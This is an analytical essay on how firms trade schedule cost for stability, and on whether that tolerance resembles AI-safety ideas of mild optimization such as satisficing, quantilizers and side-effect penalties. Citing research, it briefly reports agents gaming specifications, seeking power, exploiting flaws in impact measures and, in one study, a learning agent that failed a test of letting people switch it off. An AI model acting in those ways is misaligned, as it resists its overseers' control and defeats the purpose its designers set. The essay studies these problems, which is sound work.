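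Managers who used the new practices overrode some or all of the software's schedule more often than not. Williams and colleagues cite a study of another retailer where managers edited 70% of schedules. If a store manager would have rewritten the solver's best schedule anyway, the store would not have achieved that schedule's calculated cost, so comparing a stable schedule with it exaggerates the accepted loss.

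An override can improve a schedule or make it worse. One manager may know that a certain employee is good at the till, information missing from the model, while another may be protecting a friend's weekend. Counting overrides doesn't show why managers made them. A company could learn more by recording the reason for each one, and could then add the common reasons to the model, for example by requiring an experienced cashier on every shift.

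Editing a schedule also takes time that nobody counts as part of its cost. The manager of a medium-sized Gap store said that the time needed to write the schedule fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half once schedules were more stable. At a large store, it fell from three days to four hours. These are individual recollections, but saving two hours a week would offset part of a small accepted loss.

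### Explanations and choices

If managers override schedules they don't understand, an explanation might persuade them to keep more of the solver's changes. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that explains what is wrong with a proposed schedule and lists possible improvements. For example, it can show that an operator lacks a required skill or that moving a job to someone else would finish the work sooner.

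They tested it with 28 employees of Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities. Each participant tried to correct some faulty schedules by hand and others with the tool. With the tool, 74% of answers were correct, compared with 54% by hand, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

The tool did much of the calculation, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations themselves helped. Revised schedules counted as correct if they passed the tool's own checks, which favoured people who could see those checks while they worked. In one question, users went in a loop because the tool kept suggesting that they move the job, when the solution was to move a piece of equipment. Leigh and colleagues say that coordinators need explanations to ensure trust in a schedule, but the study measured speed and accuracy, not trust or acceptance.

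*StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to propose work assignments, explain them and learn from workers' replies. Maritan claims more broadly that this makes the process easier for people to understand and manage, but tested the program only on a simulated consulting firm. The simulation can show whether the program estimates skills correctly, but not whether a real consultant would accept a changed assignment more readily.

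Neither study directly tested whether giving people a reason for a late change affects how they respond. Such a test would make the same kinds of late change for two groups and give only one of them a reason. The employer could then compare how often people in each group refused, arrived late or asked to swap.

There is slightly more evidence about letting people choose. The log-truck dispatchers described earlier asked for several plans to choose from, but their system isn't in use, so nobody has measured whether having a choice would lead them to override it less. At Gap, the app let employees choose which changes to accept. About 62% of part-time employees in the stores that used it posted or picked up at least one shift.

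| Notice when an employee or manager posted the shift | Share picked up through the app |
| --- | --- |
| At least a week | 72% |
| One to three days | About 50% |
| Less than 24 hours | 30% |

People were less willing or able to take on a shift as it got closer, which supports giving more weight to late changes. The real effect may be smaller than measured, because people also have less time to see a late offer.

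Both employees agreed to each completed swap, but because a swap departs from the posted schedule, a simple count of perturbations would treat it like a change imposed by a manager. In the survey, 75% of respondents in treatment stores said they had some input into which days they worked, compared with 66% in control stores. Only about half of employees responded, and the question didn't cover whether they minded changes less when they had a choice. A company that uses the number of changes to measure harm should at least count voluntary swaps separately.

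## What the accepted losses show about tolerance for mild optimization

A manager who keeps last week's roster when a cheaper one is available may want to spare the staff, have to follow a contract, or think the old roster is good enough. The accepted loss is the same in each case, but the manager is optimizing mildly only in the last. Researchers have described several ways to optimize mildly, and scheduling practice resembles some of them more than others.

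### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in 1955. As Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe it in *Satisficing*, the decision-maker sets an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and searches until an option reaches it. If nothing does, they can lower the level and keep looking. Someone buying a house might set separate levels for price and floor size without deciding how much an extra square metre is worth.

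Suppose a planner choosing among the five schedules from the machine breakdown will accept any with a cost of up to 103 and up to five changes. Schedules B (three changes, cost 103) and C (five changes, cost 102.5) both qualify, and the planner uses whichever one they find first.

Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when people know all the options and probabilities and can compute the best choice. It can do better when nobody can determine the best choice, because too much is unknown or the problem is too large. They list scheduling among the problems that can be too large, although solvers find provably optimal schedules for some smaller cases.

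In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon distinguished two ways to satisfice. A planner can simplify the problem until a computer can find its optimum, or keep the problem realistic and look for a satisfactory solution. Simon's example of simplifying was a company that faces uncertain demand and holds extra stock to keep its output and workforce steady. The best balance between the cost of holding stock and the cost of changing output and workforce was often too hard to compute. Simon and three colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic, so the best decision followed from a linear formula that needed only the expected value of future sales. Simon called the result optimal for the simplified problem and "at best" satisfactory for the real one.

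Kellogg did something similar when it optimized five months at a time instead of 18, and so did EDF's planners when they narrowed the range of dates for each reactor outage. In both cases the solver still searched for the best solution to the smaller problem.

### Quantilizers

A rule that accepts anything good enough also accepts extreme solutions. If a planner asks for any schedule that costs at most 103, a schedule that appears to cost 60 because of a data error qualifies too. A wiki entry on soft optimization edited by plex (2020) gives the example of a machine told to paint a car pink with at least a certain probability. A plan that pushes the probability to 0.99999999 qualifies, however much effort it takes. *Soft optimizer* adds that a satisficing program might build a second program that maximizes, since that is also an acceptable way to reach its goal.

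Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a partial remedy in 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), defines it as choosing at random from the top few percent of actions in some base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might be how likely a person is to take each action. If *D* is an action's probability in the base distribution and *q* is the fraction kept, a quantilizer chooses that action with probability *D*/*q* if it is above the cutoff and 0 if it is below. An action exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution.

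Suppose planners have drawn up 100 schedules that look workable, each equally likely to be used. One has a hidden flaw that would cost 1,000, and it also looks the cheapest.

| Method of choosing | Chance of choosing the flawed schedule | Expected hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the 100, at random | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 (one of the cheapest ten, at random) | 10% | 100 |
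| The cheapest | 100% | 1,000 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Picking an apple at random is very likely safe, but searching the heap for an extreme one may turn up the rotten apple.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer has the best guarantee if the stated objective overestimates performance and the base distribution is reasonably good on average. If the objective underestimates performance, either copying the base distribution or optimizing fully has a better guarantee.

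Carey also compared the methods on three simulated tasks, which involved a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. The optimizers scored well on the stated objective and badly on the intended one, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

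Choosing at random from the better options, as quantilizers do, still leaves some of the dangers of optimization. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results about power-seeking, roughly the tendency to keep options open and gain control over the future, from maximizers to quantilizers.

A scheduler with a change penalty always picks the schedule with the best weighted total, so it is not a quantilizer, even though both stay near what people already do. In the table above, always picking the flawed schedule makes it 100 times as likely as it was among the planners' schedules. Carey points out that with a continuous range of actions, methods that maximize a weighted sum of optimization and imitation have no limit on how badly they can do.

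### Penalties for side effects

Change penalties have a much closer relative in research on how to stop robots and other learning systems from doing unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a total reward of

task reward − *β* × deviation from a baseline

where *β* sets the weight on deviations. This has the same form as adding a charge for each change to the cost of a schedule. A robot crossing a room should take a slightly longer path to avoid breaking a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A moderate penalty allows for both, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

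The choice of baseline causes problems here too. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simulated restaurant, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may then put it back on the belt to fall, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

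Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, then projecting what follows from each to catch delayed effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline.

The penalty also depends on how deviation is measured. One simple measure considers only how easily the robot can return to the baseline. Once it can't return, the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access over all the states the robot could otherwise have reached, so the penalty rises with the number of vases broken.

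Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals. Their penalty is

Σ |*Q*(action) − *Q*(doing nothing)|

where each *Q* is the best total reward the robot could still collect for one of these other goals. They divide the sum by a scaling factor and multiply it by a weight *λ*. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, although the learning version failed a test of whether it would let people switch it off. With *λ* above 1, the robot never ended an episode by reaching its goal.

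Turner and colleagues interpret *λ* loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated objective might be. A manager could raise a change penalty for the same reason. If the model's costs might be wrong, a schedule that has already worked in practice has an advantage that the model doesn't include.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that impact penalties reduce some side effects but leave important problems unsolved. One is how heavily to weight the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise the weight after harmful outcomes and lower it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm stays close to a target.

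Small side effects and mild optimization are different aims. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a program that paints one car pink and then searches through strange possibilities to lower its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place. Such a search could exploit a small flaw in the measure. Schedule A, the solution to the minimal perturbation problem, is a modest version of the same pursuit of low impact, since it costs 5 more than B to avoid one change.

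### Three explanations for a stable schedule

The same choice of B can come from very different decisions.

| Explanation | How it leads to schedule B |
| --- | --- |
| Full optimization of a broader objective | At a charge of 2 per change, B has the lowest total |
| Full optimization within a restricted set | With at most three changes allowed, B has the lowest cost |
| Willingness to stop short | Any cost below 105 is acceptable, and B was the first such schedule the planner saw |

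Change penalties belong in the first row. Change limits and frozen periods belong in the second, because the solver looks for the best schedule that the rules permit. None of these methods makes the solver stop before it reaches the best answer. The organization may give up performance on the original objective, but it still gets the best result it can under the terms it set.

Under the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's (2015) rule, a person may choose an option simply because it is good enough to meet some threshold, even when a better one is available. The word "simply" excludes a manager who keeps B to avoid overtime or a dispute with a supplier, because that manager has a further reason. Once the comparison includes that reason, B may be the best option.

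This makes real satisficing hard to find. *We Are Optimizers* objects that if a defender of satisficing gives the chosen option special value, the option becomes optimal in that respect. It also notes that other people can't see how someone made a decision. An analyst can nearly always invent a cost of change that makes a manager's choice optimal, but that doesn't show the manager had it in mind.

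A better test would remove the effort and disruption that could explain the choice. Suppose a planner is looking at two finished schedules that make the same three changes to the published plan. They differ only in which of two identical ovens bakes a batch, and nobody has been told yet which oven it will be. One schedule costs 103, and the other costs 102 because its oven is already hot. A planner who understands this and still uses the one that costs 103, because anything below 105 will do, is satisficing in Tenenbaum's sense.

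Varying the order in which planners see the schedules would also help show how they choose. A planner who values each change at 2 should choose B from the five schedules in any order. One who takes the first schedule that costs less than 105 would choose B, C, D or E, depending on the order. Planners would need to see all five before deciding, because otherwise they might stop early only to save the effort of looking further.

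In ordinary practice, the closest thing to mild optimization is a solver that stops within 5% of the optimum, but much of the reason for stopping is computing time. If another hour of computing costs $10 and would probably save $5, stopping is the best choice once the objective includes the cost of computing. The planner also doesn't know that a better schedule exists, because the optimality gap is only an upper limit on the possible improvement. In the tests by Gupta and Maravelias, the possible improvement was on average far smaller than the gap.

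The evidence would be much stronger if a firm had already found a schedule that was worth $50,000 a year and required no one to change anything, but left it unused because profits were high enough. Some researchers want to build software that stops at a good enough result in the same way. The SatisfIA project, described in *Aspiration-Based, Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs*, works on programs that meet goals set as constraints instead of maximizing an objective.

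### What choosing schedule B reveals

As with the change penalties earlier, if a manager sees all five schedules, considers every change equally bad and picks B, they must count each change as a loss of between 0.67 and 5.

The manager accepted a 3% loss for stability, but this doesn't show a general willingness to lose 3%. The same manager might refuse to pay a supplier 3% more for the same goods. It also doesn't show that 3% is the most the manager would give up for stability, or that they would always give up that much. Suppose avoiding each change is worth 2 to the manager, and D costs 90 instead of 101. Including the changes, B totals 109 and D totals 102, so the manager switches to D. The loss accepted for stability therefore depends on which schedules are available, even when the manager's preferences stay the same.

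A choice made under a rule reveals less about the manager's preferences. If the staff contract allows only three changes, B is the cheapest schedule the manager can legally use, whatever they think a change is worth. And if a modeller has fixed most of the old decisions before running the solver, which Brown and colleagues describe as common, the manager may never learn that E exists. In that case, not choosing E doesn't show a preference against it.

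Even choosing C wouldn't prove that the planner was satisficing. No fixed penalty per change can explain that choice, but a planner optimizing under a limit of five changes would also make it.

### How far the losses support tolerance

There is still a good case that accepted losses show some kind of tolerance. For decades, organizations in many industries have turned down cheaper schedules with their own money at stake. Many of the measured losses are only a few percent, and some are too small to distinguish from solver error. Dupin and Talbi found that many reactor plans cost almost the same, so a utility that misses the best one may lose little.

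The reasons for keeping a schedule can also resemble the reasons for mild optimization. Kellogg's managers preferred a plan that scored worse on the model's objective, which left out shelf life. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty to guard against such mistakes in an objective.

The accepted losses are fairly convincing evidence that organizations can function well without reaching the optimum of the objective in their software. They are much weaker evidence that organizations would accept less than the best if that objective included everything they care about.

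Firms mostly adopt stable schedules when stability is cheap. Suppose a stable schedule would raise costs at ten firms by 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 40%. If firms adopt it only when the loss is 5% or less, the average loss is 2.3% among adopters but 10.2% across all ten. A researcher who visits only the adopters will conclude that stability costs little everywhere. Published results may be selected in the same way, since a company has little reason to advertise a method it tried and dropped.

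Researchers do publish some large losses, such as 22% more travel time for identical arrival times and up to 60% higher costs for fixing order quantities in advance, which makes the publication problem less serious. But these figures come from models, so they don't show that any organization was willing to accept losses that large. It would be more useful to offer organizations stable schedules with losses of different sizes and record refusals as well as acceptances.

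Costs missing from the model may also cancel the loss. At Gap, adding steadier shifts and several other practices raised productivity by 5.1%, so a shop that pays 2% more in wages to keep its roster stable could come out ahead. If the manager expects this, keeping the roster is an attempt to do better, not a sacrifice. A manager who keeps it without expecting such a benefit may be giving something up. The shop's accounts would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask managers what they believed when they chose.

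A small number of changes can also have large effects. Cancelling an operation and moving a staff meeting may each count as one change. This is the same problem as with one vase or a hundred. Planners can weight the operation more heavily, but only if they thought of the difference beforehand.

A tight limit on changes doesn't make the search mild either. A schedule with 500 yes-or-no decisions has 20,708,500 possible sets of three changes. Many will be infeasible, but the solver can still search the rest for the lowest cost. Suppose the data fail to show that the only night pharmacist is on leave. Assigning no one else that night might then appear to be an unusually low-cost repair, so the solver would tend to select it. The limit protects whatever depends on the 497 unchanged decisions, but the hospital could still have no pharmacist that night.

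Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose a company lets its solver change five of the 500 assignments in a repeating roster each week, and each new roster becomes the next baseline. After 100 weeks, every assignment could be different, even though no single week looked disruptive. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step has the same weakness. For quantilizers, the limits multiply across choices. If *q* is 0.1, three separate choices can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

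A company can limit this drift by also penalizing differences from a roster several months old. The penalty will discourage some changes that new customers or staff have made necessary, much as the robot in the sushi restaurant resists changes it didn't cause. Someone would have to update the older roster periodically and decide which of the accumulated changes to keep.

### If machines carried out the plan

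Many of the problems with late schedule changes arise because people have to rearrange childcare, learn the routine of a different shift or come to work at an unexpected hour. If machines did the work, these problems would largely disappear, and organizations might be less willing to give up performance for stability.

But moving work between machines takes time and resources. *Analysis and Experimental Study of Heuristics for Job Scheduling Reoptimization Problems* (Iwanir and Tamir, 2018) models factories and data centres where a job can move to another machine after a breakdown or when new equipment arrives. Each possible move has a price, and a job can also take longer after it moves. Moving a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one) in a data centre means copying its memory and warming up the new host. A move in a factory may require transport and a new setup.

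Suppose a computing job would finish in 60 minutes on its current server and 50 minutes on another. If moving it adds 6 minutes, the job should move, because it would still finish 4 minutes earlier, but if moving it adds 12 minutes, the job should stay. The time a move takes can therefore justify keeping the old assignment even when the change wouldn't disrupt anyone's plans.

Iwanir and Tamir consider two tasks that planners of human work also face: reaching an optimal schedule with the lowest moving cost, and finding the best schedule within a budget for moves. They prove that the second is NP-hard when the objective is the sum of the jobs' finishing times, even if the only change is one additional machine.

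In *Reallocation Problems in Scheduling* (2013), Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues use one model for a doctor's patients and a computer's jobs. Each patient or job takes one time slot and must be scheduled within a given period. They write that real schedule changes can cost "equipment, computation, or tempers". The scheduler can produce a new optimum after every request if moving a job costs nothing, but every assignment is final if the cost is infinite. For any cost in between, the scheduler has to weigh schedule quality against the cost of moving jobs.

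In a tightly packed schedule, one new appointment can force nearly everyone else to move. Bender and colleagues limit these cascades by giving priority to whoever has the least choice. A patient who is free only from 9 to 10 can take the slot of someone free from 8 to 10, who can then take the slot of someone free from 8 to 12. If the periods fit inside one another like this, each displaced patient has at least twice as much free time as the one before, so even with periods of up to 1,024 slots, one new patient displaces at most ten others.

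With enough spare capacity, a more elaborate method that reserves backup slots keeps the number of moves almost constant, however many jobs there are. At most one job has to change machines per request. The spare capacity has its own cost, which a comparison of schedules for the same machines would leave out. A data centre might therefore buy extra servers to keep its schedules stable, even if every schedule it uses is optimal for the servers it has.

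The size of the moving cost matters more than whether a person or a machine does the work. Suppose a change costs 2 when people carry out the five schedules and 0.1 when robots do. Switching to robots changes the best choice from B to E and reduces the accepted loss from 3 to 0. But if each change also requires cleaning a chemical vessel at a cost of 2, the company should keep B even after robots replace its operators. Machine costs are often easier to measure, so there is less reason to add a large penalty as a precaution.

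Even when work is automated, people outside the workplace may depend on the old plan. A van that comes at 9 one morning and at 4 the next afternoon inconveniences the shopkeeper whether or not it has a driver. A fully automated factory can leave its suppliers with parts they made for a cancelled order. Automation would remove the disruption to workers, which is probably a large share of the total in shops and hospitals and a much smaller share where most of the disruption falls on contractors or customers.

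A warehouse that replaced its pickers with robots would be a direct test. Its planners could record which schedule they chose, and which cheaper ones they turned down, before and after the change. The models of Bender, Iwanir and their colleagues suggest that the accepted losses would shrink as moving a job became cheaper. If the planners started to take every saving larger than the cost of the moves, that would suggest that they had accepted the earlier losses to spare the staff. If they still turned down savings that they knew about and could have had at no cost, they would be settling for a schedule that was good enough.
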